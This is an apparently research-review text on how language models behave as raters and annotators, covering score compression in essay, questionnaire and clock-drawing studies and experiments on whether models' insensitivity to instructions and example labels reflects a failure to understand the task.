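The chatbots answered "No" to about 97% of these comments on each question, only four to six percentage points more than the humans. But they flagged an average of 14 comments as hateful, compared with 46 for the humans. Pramanik and colleagues put the share of missed comments at 79% for hate and 75% for sarcasm. These figures are uncertain because one of their charts shows the chatbots' rate of hateful labels as 1.85%, while the counts in the table give 2.8%.

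The counts also don't show whether the chatbots flagged the same comments as the humans. On the shared sample, the chatbots' chance-corrected agreement with each other was about 0.39 for hate, so their rare "Yes" answers depended partly on something in the comments that they all responded to. For sarcasm, agreement was zero, meaning that when one chatbot labeled a comment sarcastic, the others were no more likely than usual to do so. Claude's total of 33 sarcastic comments, close to the human total of 35, is weak evidence that it recognized sarcasm.

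Pramanik and colleagues blame the instruction to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when unsure. This can't be the whole explanation, since the human annotators received the same instruction, and Claude labeled far more comments positive or negative than they did. The chatbots' prompt also asked them to favor neutral labels where appropriate, which the shared guidelines did not. Pramanik and colleagues report no run without the instruction, which would have tested their explanation directly. They gave the chatbots a whole file of comments and asked for a file of labels in return, so the results may not apply to a model that receives one comment per prompt. The paper identifies the chatbots only by brand, so it is unclear how they compare with current models.

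### Questionnaires in which nobody chooses the lowest answer

Some researchers try out a questionnaire on a language model before paying for human respondents. The model answers as an invented person, or persona. Its answers as a whole should be distributed like those of real people, although no single answer is correct for a persona.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, compared questionnaire answers from 6,245 Korean adults with answers that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, gave for 1,300 personas. The personas matched the population in age, education, region and sex. The questionnaire asked whether people could do 14 tasks without help, such as sending a file or scanning for malware, seven on a computer and seven on a mobile device. Each question had four possible answers, from "not at all" to "very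 much", and the model answered one question for one persona at a time.

The model's answers were far from constant, but it rarely used the bottom of the scale. Humans chose "not at all" for 21.5% of their answers about computers and 13.7% of those about mobile devices, while the model chose it 43 times in 18,200 answers, or about 0.2%. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86.3% of the real respondents answered "not at all" to all seven computer questions, but none of the personas did. At the top of the scale, the shares were similar, with 11.2% of personas and 10.7% of humans answering "very much" to all seven computer questions.

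Song and Hong also calculated Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a questionnaire's internal consistency. It was 0.944 for the model's answers about computers and 0.965 for the humans'. For mobile devices, the two values were 0.937 and 0.938. A researcher who checked only this coefficient would have found nothing wrong. For a questionnaire with k questions, the formula is:

> alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the questions / variance of the total scores)

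For a fixed number of questions, alpha depends only on the ratio of the summed question variances to the variance of the total scores. For the humans' answers to the seven questions about computers, this ratio is about 0.173, so alpha is 7/6 × (1 − 0.173) = 0.965. In the model's answers, the summed question variances were 45% of their human value, and the variance of the totals was 41% of its human value. The ratio was therefore only slightly higher, at 0.173 × 0.45 / 0.41 = 0.190, and alpha was about 0.945. On the mobile questions, both variances were 51% of their human values, so alpha was almost the same.

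If every answer moved halfway toward the middle of the scale, all the variances would fall to a quarter of their original values and alpha would stay the same. Alpha is high when respondents who score high on one question also score high on the others, whichever part of the scale they use.

Some of the variation was lost because the personas contained no direct information about digital skills. The model had no basis for distinguishing a retired farmer who had never used a computer from a similar one who had. Song and Hong tested this explanation by adding details about each persona's device access and use, taken from matched human respondents. The share of "not at all" answers rose to about 1.3%, still less than a tenth of the human rate. Reversing the order of the answers and removing an instruction to avoid stereotypes had even less effect.

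Of the personas with added details, 25 had not used the internet in the past month. For these, the model gave the lowest answer to 17% of the computer questions and the second-lowest to 75%. It clearly responded to the information, since 92% of its answers were in the bottom half of the scale. But real people who reported no internet use in that period gave the lowest answer 78% of the time.

This experiment used one older model, but the pattern extends to much stronger ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work and organizational change. All 37 chose the ends of the scale less often than the employees did, by 12 to 27 percentage points. They also measured how much each respondent's answers varied from question to question. The standard deviation was 1.19 points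 for the humans and averaged 0.79 for the models:

| Respondent | Standard deviation of answers |
|---|---|
| Humans | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.66 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest model in the table, came closest to the human spread. Greater capability evidently did not remove the compression, and neither did explicitly telling the models to avoid such biases or giving them examples of real people's answers. In 79% of comparisons, the models' alpha was higher than the humans', so an analyst could have mistaken the loss of variation for better data.

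### Clock drawings

In the clock-drawing test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a human scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Doctors use the test to screen for cognitive impairment, so the lowest scores matter most.

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings by older Americans, using a short description of each score. They selected 100 drawings for each human score from 1 to 5, and all 97 available drawings with a score of 0, so any lack of extreme scores from the models cannot be explained by too few very good or very bad drawings.

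Humans gave 97 drawings a 0, and GPT-5 gave 57 of those a 1. Humans gave 100 drawings a 5, and GPT-5 gave 60 of those a 4, while Gemini gave only 3 of them a 5. In screening, a score of 3 or below counts as a sign of impairment. By that rule, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 19% of the drawings that humans had scored 4 or 5, the newer GPT-5.4 flagged 55%, and Gemini flagged 72%.

On a scale from 0 to 5, any error at either end must be inward. To test whether the models made more inward errors than other imperfect raters, Zhang and colleagues trained an image model on scored drawings from the same survey. Inward errors made up 25.6% of this model's scores and 34.0% of GPT-5's. As the human score increased, the two models' average scores rose at nearly the same rate, with slopes that differed by 0.049. GPT-5's compression was real but modest. Most of its errors were a single point, and it came within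 one point of the human score on 92% of drawings.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can give extreme scores but tends to avoid them. Their counts support this at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0 and to only 2 of the 100 that humans had scored 1, so its scores distinguished the two groups, but it applied a stricter standard for a 0 than the humans did. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that humans had scored 5 and to 26 of those they had scored 4. A rater that was only reluctant to give a 5 would still give it more often to the better drawings, so GPT-5 seems not to have distinguished a 4 from a 5 in the way the human scorers did.

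The effect of examples fits this interpretation. In a second run, Zhang and colleagues put 30 scored drawings in the prompt, five for each score. In a third run, they removed the medical terms, in case the model was avoiding extreme scores because those scores looked like diagnoses.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Correct on drawings scored 0 | Correct on drawings scored 5 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
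| Score descriptions only | 35% | 22% | 0.67 |
| With 30 scored drawings | 41% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Without medical terms | 37% | 5% | 0.82 |

The examples more than doubled GPT-5's accuracy at the top of the scale, where it had failed to separate the two groups, but helped much less at the bottom, where it could already do so. Removing the medical terms made the ratings at the top worse, so medical caution is an unlikely cause. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini's and Claude's ratings also remained compressed after the models saw examples, but they give these accuracy figures only for GPT-5. GPT-5 also erred toward the middle of the scale on 386 drawings from Thailand. The tests ran between March and May 2026, and stronger models have since replaced all four models tested.

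### Essays and the noise in human scores

Sunkavalli's essay study seems to be the clearest case of compression. Its Portuguese part has 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The 12 judges ranged from Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, to Anthropic's expensive Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores averaged 62 points above the human scores on the fifth of the essays that humans scored lowest, and 216 points below on the fifth that humans scored highest.

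The gap is larger for the strongest essays because these judges also scored lower than humans overall, by an average of 88 points. After adjusting for that difference, their scores were about 150 points higher than the human scores for the weakest essays and 128 points lower for the strongest, so the pattern is nearly symmetrical.

Noise in the human scores can produce some of this symmetry even if the judge gives every essay its true score. Suppose that essays average 600 in true quality, and a human marker sometimes scores too high and sometimes too low. Among the essays that the marker gave 800, more would be 700-point essays marked generously than 900-point essays marked harshly, because 700-point essays are more common. The true quality of this group might average 740, so a perfect judge would score it 60 points below the marker on average. By the same logic, the judge would average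 460 on the essays that the marker gave 400. This effect, called regression to the mean, would make the judge appear to overrate weak essays and underrate strong ones.

Two independent human scores for each essay solve this problem. Sunkavalli had them for four sets of English essays, and used the first rater's scores to sort the essays into weak and strong and the second rater's scores to measure the judges' errors. A lucky mark from the first rater tells us nothing about the second rater's mistakes, so a perfect judge would no longer show the pattern. The results differed from set to set:

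- On the first set, all 11 judges available for the English essays remained too generous to weak essays relative to strong ones. From the weakest to the strongest, the typical judge's error shifted by 0.72 points on a scale with a range of 5.
- On another, all 11 judges again showed compression, with a typical shift of 3.28 points on a range of 12.
- On a third, there was no compression.
- On a set of long narrative essays, the pattern reversed. The typical judge separated weak and strong essays more than the human raters did, by 2.04 points on a range of 25.

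The Brazilian figures use only one human score per essay, so Sunkavalli treats them as upper limits. Even the English check does not separate the effect of a narrow range of scores from that of other scoring errors. A judge that used the whole scale but misjudged many essays would give some of the strongest essays low scores and some of the weakest high ones, so on average it would also be too harsh at the top and too generous at the bottom.

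The slope of the judge's scores on the human scores makes the two causes explicit. It is the number of points by which the judge's score rises, on average, when the human score rises by one:

> slope = correlation between judge and human × (standard deviation of judge's scores / standard deviation of human scores)

A judge can have a slope of 0.5 because its scores have the same spread as the human scores but a correlation of 0.5 with them, or because they correlate perfectly but have half the spread. On the Brazilian essays, the judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so even with the same spread as the human scores, the judges' scores would have risen only about half as fast.

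### Newer essay judges

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three low-priced models from September 2026 that rank below their companies' best. The models scored 258 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12 on six qualities, such as grammar and vocabulary, from 1 to 5. Two trained humans had scored the same essays.

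| Share of scores | Level 1 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19% | 4% |

All three models almost never used the top of the scale, but two of them used the bottom far more than the humans did. This pattern reflects much harsher scoring rather than avoidance of extremes, although counting only the high scores would have made it look like compression. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every score, exact agreement with the human label rose from 29.8% to 59.6% for Gemini and from 14.1% to 46.8% for Luna. The two humans agreed with each other 51.4% of the time.

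Some compression remained, because adding a constant does not change the slope. The slopes ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 across the three models and Jev, a specialized model that returns only probabilities for fixed answers, compared with 0.50 between the two human raters. This comparison understates the compression, because the models were compared with the average of two human scores, which contains less noise than a single score.

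Jev's results help separate the two causes of a low slope. Its scores agreed with the human ranking of the essays about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.48 in both cases. Its slope was only 0.37, however, and if it ordered the essays as well as a human, the lower slope must come largely from a narrower spread of scores.

Fine-tuning reduced the severity of the ratings more than it reduced their compression. Perplexity's Decider, a model fine-tuned for the same kind of task as Jev, agreed exactly with the human label on up to 51.0% of scores without correction, almost the same rate as the human raters. But it put only about 11% of its scores at levels 4 and 5, less than half the human share.

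A compressed judge can still rank essays well. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) compares four judges on two essay collections, one of which is the learner essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used. GPT-5.4 mini separated the essays least on most of the writing qualities the judges had in common. Even so, the judges' overall scores had rank correlations with the human scores of 0.89 to 0.92 on the learner essays and 0.77 to 0.86 on the other collection.

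### Where models use the full range

The narrative essays in Sunkavalli's study are the clearest recent example of uncompressed ratings. On these essays, the best judge's correlation with one human rater was 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the other human rater. Qwen3-32B, one of the smaller models in the study, came closer to the human scores than the second rater did, so using the full scale evidently doesn't require a frontier model.

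Labels can also follow the items closely when the text contains clear signs of each category. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports on models that sorted descriptions of attacks by type. On bombings, the most common type, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.95 on F1, a measure that is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, and a model trained for the task scored 0.96. But on the "Unknown" category, Gemini scored 0.07 and Claude Haiku 0.03. Words such as "explosion" identify a bombing, but nothing in a description shows that human coders would file it under "Unknown".

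Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, found that changing only the numerical scale shifted judges' scores, often most strongly when the scale was narrow or started at an unusual number. Stronger and larger judges were generally better at telling good from bad and less affected by the change. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model put 98 or 99 of 100 tissue images in one class when the prompt forbade it to choose an answer, but spread its answers across classes when the prompt had no such ban.

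Compression is common, including among frontier models, though its size varies and it sometimes disappears. Near-constant answers are much more specific to particular models and tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 gave near-constant answers on fake news but distinguished between two definitions of a protest, and only two of the seven models tested on earnings calls were nearly constant on political risk. A near-constant answer on one task is therefore weak evidence that the same model will give one on another task, or that a different model will give one on the same task.

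## The view that insensitivity shows a failure to understand the task

If a model gives every essay a 4, or keeps giving the same answers after the question has changed, the simplest explanation is that it didn't understand the task. The best-known evidence for this view dates from 2021 and 2022 and concerns models far weaker than today's. The experiments changed the instruction and kept the items fixed, so they provide direct evidence about sensitivity to instructions, but using them to explain near-constant scores requires a further inference.

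### Why researchers thought models read their prompts

The experiments tested a belief that grew out of prompt-based fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to sort texts into numbered classes without being told what the numbers mean. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with three short reviews. If "This was the best pizza I've ever had" belongs to one class and "You can get better sushi for half the price" to the other, a reader can't tell where "Pizza was average. Not worth the price" belongs. The classes might separate pizza from sushi, or reviews that mention prices from reviews that don't. A short description of the task would show which distinction is intended.

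Their method supplies a description of the task by adding a sentence with a gap to each text. For restaurant reviews, one pattern was the review followed by "All in all, it was ___", and five words from "terrible" to "great" stood for one to five stars. Training adjusted the model to put the right word in the gap. With ten labelled reviews, ordinary fine-tuning got 21% of the star ratings right, about the same as guessing, while the new method got 53%. The prompts explain only part of the improvement, because the method also combined several patterns and trained on unlabelled reviews.

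In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) trained the same model with and without prompts on growing amounts of data, and measured how many more labelled examples it needed without a prompt to reach the same accuracy. On average, it needed about 280 more on RTE, a natural language inference dataset, and about 3,500 more on MNLI, a much larger one. People also learn a task faster from an explanation than from examples alone, so it was natural to suppose that prompts helped models in the same way.

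Two of Le Scao and Rush's results fit this poorly. They replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, which carry no information about the task. The prompt kept nearly all its advantage on MNLI but lost all of it on RTE. They also found that different prompts for the same task usually worked about equally well, whereas they would have expected real descriptions to vary in usefulness. The second result is weak evidence, since equally clear descriptions of one task ought to help equally. A stronger test would have to use descriptions of the wrong task.

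### Webson and Pavlick's experiment

Webson and Pavlick ran that test in 2021 and published it in 2022. They took sentence pairs from RTE and wrote more than 30 templates, which are instructions with slots for the premise and the hypothesis. Some templates described the task properly, some described a different task, some contained an irrelevant remark, and some had no text besides the pair. They scored the answers for every template against the same answer key for the inference task.

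The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. In between were several sizes of Google's T5, which had learned only to predict text, and T0 and T0++, which are versions of T5 with instruction tuning. The instruction tuning covered dozens of tasks but left out natural language inference, so neither model had practised this one. Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned the smaller models on between 4 and 256 examples, using one template at a time. OpenAI's restrictions on fine-tuning made it impractical to train GPT-3, so they put 16 solved examples in its prompt, with a different set for each sentence pair. The table gives the median accuracy in percent, with the number of examples in brackets:

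| Text added to the pair | ALBERT (32) | T5 11B (16) | T0 11B (16) | T0++ (16) | GPT-3 (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper, e.g. "Are we justified in saying that…?" | 70.2 | 66.8 | 79.4 | 83.2 | 65.3 |
| Moderately misleading, e.g. "Can that be paraphrased as…?" | 65.2 | 59.6 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 65.0 |
| Extremely misleading, e.g. "Is this a sports news?" | 70.8 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 61.7 |
| Irrelevant, e.g. a remark about making fish stock | 72.9 | 64.3 | 79.1 | 82.7 | 61.0 |
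| None | 63.2 | 55.6 | 69.9 | 75.1 | below 50 |

The models learned as quickly from templates with an irrelevant remark, such as one about fish stock, as from templates with a proper instruction. Even with only four examples to learn from, when a proper instruction should help most, ALBERT scored 58.3% under the proper templates and 63.0% under the irrelevant ones. Six of the eight models did significantly worse with at least one of the two categories of misleading templates, though not always the same one.

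The evidence on GPT-3 is weaker. Its median was four points lower under the irrelevant templates, and Webson and Pavlick treat this as no practical difference. Because of the cost and OpenAI's usage quota, they did not repeat the runs with other random selections of examples, so they could not rule out a real effect of that size.

Instruction tuning raised accuracy but made some models less responsive to the template's instructions. Moderately misleading templates lowered T5's accuracy by seven points but did not lower that of T0, which has the same size and architecture. Webson and Pavlick therefore describe instruction-tuned models as in some sense "too robust".

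Their most striking result involved no examples in the prompt. Given a template with the question of whether the text was grammatically correct, T0++ scored 78% against the answer key for the inference task. The sentences were written by experts and are all grammatical, so a model following the instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. To reach 78%, T0++ must have answered "no" to at least a quarter of the pairs. It was evidently judging inference instead of grammar.

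Webson and Pavlick note that T0++ scored the same with a proper instruction, "Are we justified in saying that…?", but this was the worst of their ten proper templates for T0++. The model averaged 82% across those ten and 64% across the five extremely misleading templates. When the question was whether the text was French, T0++ scored 48.4%, close to the 47.3% that a constant "no" would give, so it may well have been answering that question. T0++ was the only model that, when given no examples, performed significantly differently with proper templates than with every other category. Webson and Pavlick count this as a good sign, but argue that even a few successes under absurd instructions are alarming.

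### The words for the answers

The models were much more sensitive to the answer words than to the instructions. Webson and Pavlick tried 13 sets of answer words, including "yes" and "no", near-equivalents such as "true" and "false", arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and reversed pairs in which "no" meant that the hypothesis followed. With 32 examples and the best proper template, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points higher when "yes" and "no" had their usual meanings than when they were reversed, a larger effect than that of any change of instruction.

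Slower learning with reversed words is to be expected of a model that has some grasp of what "yes" and "no" mean. But the answer words affected learning more than the instruction did. T0 learned much faster when the template asked whether the paragraph starts with "the" and the answers were "yes" and "no" than when it properly described the inference task and the answers were "cat" and "dog". A person who understood the proper instruction would only have to work out which animal stood for which answer. Many models had trouble reaching 60% with arbitrary words even after 64 examples.

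Models learned much more slowly when the answer words were "agree" and "disagree" than when they were the close synonyms "yes" and "no", and the gap closed only at 256 examples. These models were very sensitive to small changes in the wording of the answers but insensitive to large changes in the meaning of the instruction, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if they understood the task.

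### From unchanged answers to a lack of understanding

The argument that people draw from such results has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A rater that understands a task answers differently when the task changes, or when the relevant feature of the item changes.
2. This model's answers do not change.
3. Therefore this model has not understood the task.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Webson and Pavlick support the second premise by comparing accuracies, which is less direct than comparing answers. If a model has 78% accuracy under each of two templates but gets no pair wrong under both, its answers differ on 44% of the pairs. Similar accuracy is therefore possible even if many answers change, though the effects of those changes on accuracy would have to cancel out across dozens of templates.

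Webson and Pavlick's own conclusion is more cautious than the argument above, and harder to refute. They write that their results cast doubt on whether models understand instructions in any way that resembles how people do. If a model does just as well after a remark about fish stock as it does under a proper instruction, its good performance is not evidence that it followed the instruction. This removes a reason for believing that the model understands, but doesn't prove that it doesn't. Their comparison with people also rests on an assumption, since they did not test how human readers respond to the same templates.

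This evidence concerns insensitivity to the prompt, not flat scores. T0++ must have told the pairs apart to score 78% under the question about grammar. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite combination on fake news, responding to the instruction but not to differences between the items. Evidence that a model disregards its instruction is therefore not evidence that it disregards the items, or the reverse.

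The argument from flat scores relies on the other half of the first premise. Suppose a model is told to rate how well an essay supports its claim, and it gives a 4 both to a well-supported essay and to a copy with the evidence removed. Concluding that the model failed to understand the task requires the further assumption that a rater who grasped the difference would express it on this scale. A rater could notice the difference and still think that both essays fall within the range of a 4. The assumption is most plausible when the difference is large, the scale has room to show it and the instruction describes each level. These conditions were nearly met when GPT-5 failed to separate the best clock drawings from the second-best, but that failure concerned only one boundary on the scale.

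### Competence and compliance

Webson and Pavlick discuss two other reasons why answers might not change with the instruction. A person who understands an instruction perfectly may lack the competence to do the task, or may choose not to comply.

Models without instruction tuning may be unable to do the task when they have no examples. They scored barely above chance under every template, so a bad instruction could hardly lower their scores. Webson and Pavlick therefore rely mainly on the results with examples, where the models did the task reasonably well. A more radical objection is that no model works out whether one sentence follows from another. They might all rely on shortcuts, such as counting shared words, in which case an instruction about inference would not matter to them. Webson and Pavlick reply that in preliminary tests, their models also did fairly well on HANS, a set of sentence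 pairs designed to defeat such shortcuts.

Webson and Pavlick argue that the models did not skip the instruction entirely, because a model that did would do equally well with every template. Proper and irrelevant templates generally worked better than misleading ones and much better than none. The models might instead have noticed the instruction but found the shortcuts easier. Webson and Pavlick answer that the models trained on the same examples, with the same shortcuts available, under every template, so shortcuts alone cannot explain why some templates worked better than others.

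The reply on compliance rules out total disregard of the prompt, but it does not rule out a more likely kind of noncompliance, in which a model may process a question about grammar and still answer the question that usually accompanies two such sentences. The reply also weakens the main argument. It shows that the models were not ignoring the prompt by pointing to differences in their behavior between categories of template, but the second premise requires that their behavior did not change with the prompt.

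The models may have responded to the form of the prompt. The irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks, followed by a question mark. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, ALBERT and T0 became substantially less accurate with the irrelevant templates but not with proper ones. A premise followed by a quoted statement and a question mark looks much like a question about whether the statement is true, even with a remark about fish stock in between. The irrelevant templates may have contained a rudimentary version of the right instruction. This would help explain why they worked so well, and it makes them weaker evidence of incomprehension than the question about grammar, which is clearly a different task.

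### Random labels in the examples

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) seemed to extend the argument from instructions to examples. The researchers gave models 16 solved examples in the prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. If the models were learning the task from the examples, this should have ruined their performance. In nearly all tests, with six models of up to 175 billion parameters and up to 26 datasets, scores fell by no more than five points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

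Other changes to the examples reduced performance more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what kinds of text and answers to expect, while the ability to match texts to answers comes from earlier training. They cite Webson and Pavlick in support of a similar view of instructions, that they bring out an ability the model already has but cannot teach it a new task. This diagnosis is milder than a failure to understand because, on this view, the model does identify the task, but from the format and the answer words, with little help from the rule that the examples illustrate.

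Later work showed that the loss varied widely around its small average. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the test on 17 datasets with slightly different methods. Accuracy fell by an average of about 0.3 points for every percentage point of labels that were wrong, so random labels on a two-way task would lower it by about 15 points. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was about 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. The datasets where labels hardly mattered were mostly ones on which the models did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so some of the apparent insensitivity was a lack of competence.

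Random labels are also a poor test of whether a model can learn from examples, because they contain no rule to learn, and a model can sensibly disregard them and label the texts in the usual way. Consistently reversed labels do contain a rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled every positive example "negative" and every negative example "positive", made similar swaps on other two-way tasks, and scored the answers against the original key. A model that follows the examples should then score well below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3's accuracy fell only to chance.

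Instruction tuning made models worse at following reversed labels. Scored against the original labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability. Instruction tuning probably strengthened PaLM's tendency to use "positive" and "negative" in their ordinary senses, rather than weakening its understanding of examples, especially since Wei and colleagues found that it improved learning from examples with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". The models that Webson and Pavlick called too robust may have had a similar tendency.

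Results for small models are mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models shown reversed labels matched them on about 52% of film reviews, which is close to chance. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with just over a billion parameters learned swapped labels on tasks where the answer depends on the text in the prompt. A failure to follow reversed labels on one task is therefore not a general limit of small models.

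The labels in the examples can produce constant answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced the random-label finding on six models of up to 8 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned, and then gave all the examples the same label. In the main task, the model read a short description of a dog or a cat and had to name the animal. With a balanced set of eight examples, Qwen3-8B identified 86% of the dogs. With seven examples labelled "cat", it identified 42%, and with all eight labelled "cat", it identified none. When Liu used several nonsense words as labels, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The models apparently treated the labels in the examples as a list of permitted answers.

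Without any examples, most of these models got 90% to 100% of the animals right. The choice of examples caused Qwen3-8B's unbroken run of "cat", but a researcher who saw only those answers might conclude that the model could not tell the animals apart. It is worth running the same items with no examples or with balanced ones before attributing a constant answer to a lack of understanding.

### Tests on newer models

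Researchers still cite Webson and Pavlick's experiment as evidence about language models in general. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), for example, takes it to show that what a prompt means is not reliably connected to what the model computes. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) builds on it by searching for irrelevant prompts that produce high scores. But results from ALBERT, T0 and the original GPT-3 cannot establish how current models treat instructions.

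In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) tested the next generation of models, Meta's LLaMA and its instruction-tuned version, Alpaca, with up to 65 billion parameters, on a hard set of inference problems. They varied ten features of the prompt and the model, including the number of examples and the balance of their labels, which gave 1,536 combinations. The choice between instructions with the same meaning affected the answers far more than anything about the examples did. Models of that period could therefore be very sensitive to an instruction's wording, whether or not they responded to its meaning.

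*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models react less to changes in the prompt than the models they were built from, and attributes this to a better understanding of what the prompt is for. Webson and Pavlick, however, saw similar steadiness as a failure to understand. A model should keep its answer when only the wording changes and revise it when the task changes, so the two readings are compatible and steadiness alone supports neither.

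The closest recent counterpart to Webson and Pavlick's experiment uses instructions that conflict with a familiar task. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models to answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They deal with competence directly by counting only the items that a model gets right under the normal instruction. Their failure rate is the share of those items on which the model still gives the normal answer after being told not to:

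| Qwen3.5 model | Accuracy on reading questions, normal instruction | Failure rate, reading questions | Failure rate, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70% | 96% | 94% |
| 2B | 81% | 98% | 84% |
| 4B | 91% | 81% | 37% |
| 9B | 93% | 25% | 50% |
| 27B | 95% | 4% | 9% |

The smallest models behaved much like T0++ with the question about grammar, answering the usual question regardless of the instruction. The 27B model nearly always followed the instruction, even though it is small compared with the frontier models of 2026. Insensitivity is therefore not a permanent feature of language models, whatever it shows about the models that have it. Mamaev and colleagues' results with competing definitions of a protest also suggest this.

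The intermediate figures are harder to interpret. The 9B model's failure rate on the reading questions was 25%, but each question has four options, so a model that picked at random would have the same rate. On sentences from financial news, the 9B model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three wordings of the instruction. It must have followed some wordings and not others, although all three asked for the same thing.

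High failure rates also do not prove that the small models misunderstood. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and, for the reading questions and reviews, took the answer from the probabilities of the first token. A model had to find the right answer and choose a different one without writing anything in between, which may be too hard for a small model even if it understands the request. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measure detects failures but does not identify the cause.

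The arithmetic results suggest that habit can also cause insensitivity. The 27B model solved 97% of the simple word problems in a collection called MultiArith under the normal instruction. When told to double the result, it gave the undoubled answer to 18% of the problems it could solve, while the 9B model did so on only 5%. The 27B model rarely made this mistake on two other collections of word problems with the same instructions, so it probably understood what doubling meant.

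## The view that the model knows more than its answers show

If a model understands an instruction to double a result but still gives the undoubled number, its answer understates what it can do. Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion, perhaps while tired or distracted. Some researchers think language models need the same distinction. In their view, a model can answer "yes" to nearly everything and still have the information that separates right answers from wrong ones, because the question-and-answer format fails to bring it out.

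Much of this argument has been about grammar, where researchers can test a model either by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical or by measuring the probability it assigns to the sentence.

### Three models that mostly said "yes"

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested three OpenAI models on 80 English sentences. The models were text-davinci-002 (davinci2), text-davinci-003 (davinci3) and an early version of ChatGPT. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. One phenomenon was center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. For example, "The cake that the girl who the teacher praised was delicious" is ungrammatical because "the girl" has no verb. Every prompt asked whether the sentence was grammatically correct in English.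 Each model received each sentence ten times, for 2,400 answers in total.

| | davinci2 | davinci3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | 60% | 89% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 59% | 56% | 57% |
| "Yes" to grammatical sentences | 69% | 95% | 82% |
| "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences | 51% | 84% | 68% |

The last two rows follow from the first two, because half the sentences were grammatical. The gap between them is Youden's J, which was only 0.11 for davinci3. That model was right about nearly all the grammatical sentences mainly because it answered "yes" to nearly every sentence. Across the three models, accuracy on ungrammatical sentences was above chance for only one of the eight phenomena, a kind of agreement between noun and verb.

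The answers were also unstable. Dentella and colleagues estimated that a model changed its answer about 22% of the time when given the same sentence again. Models that ignored the sentences and said "yes" at the rates in the table would have changed their answers about 35% of the time, so the answers probably did depend on the sentence to some extent. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" rose from 75% to 85%, so the instability had made the bias look smaller than it was.

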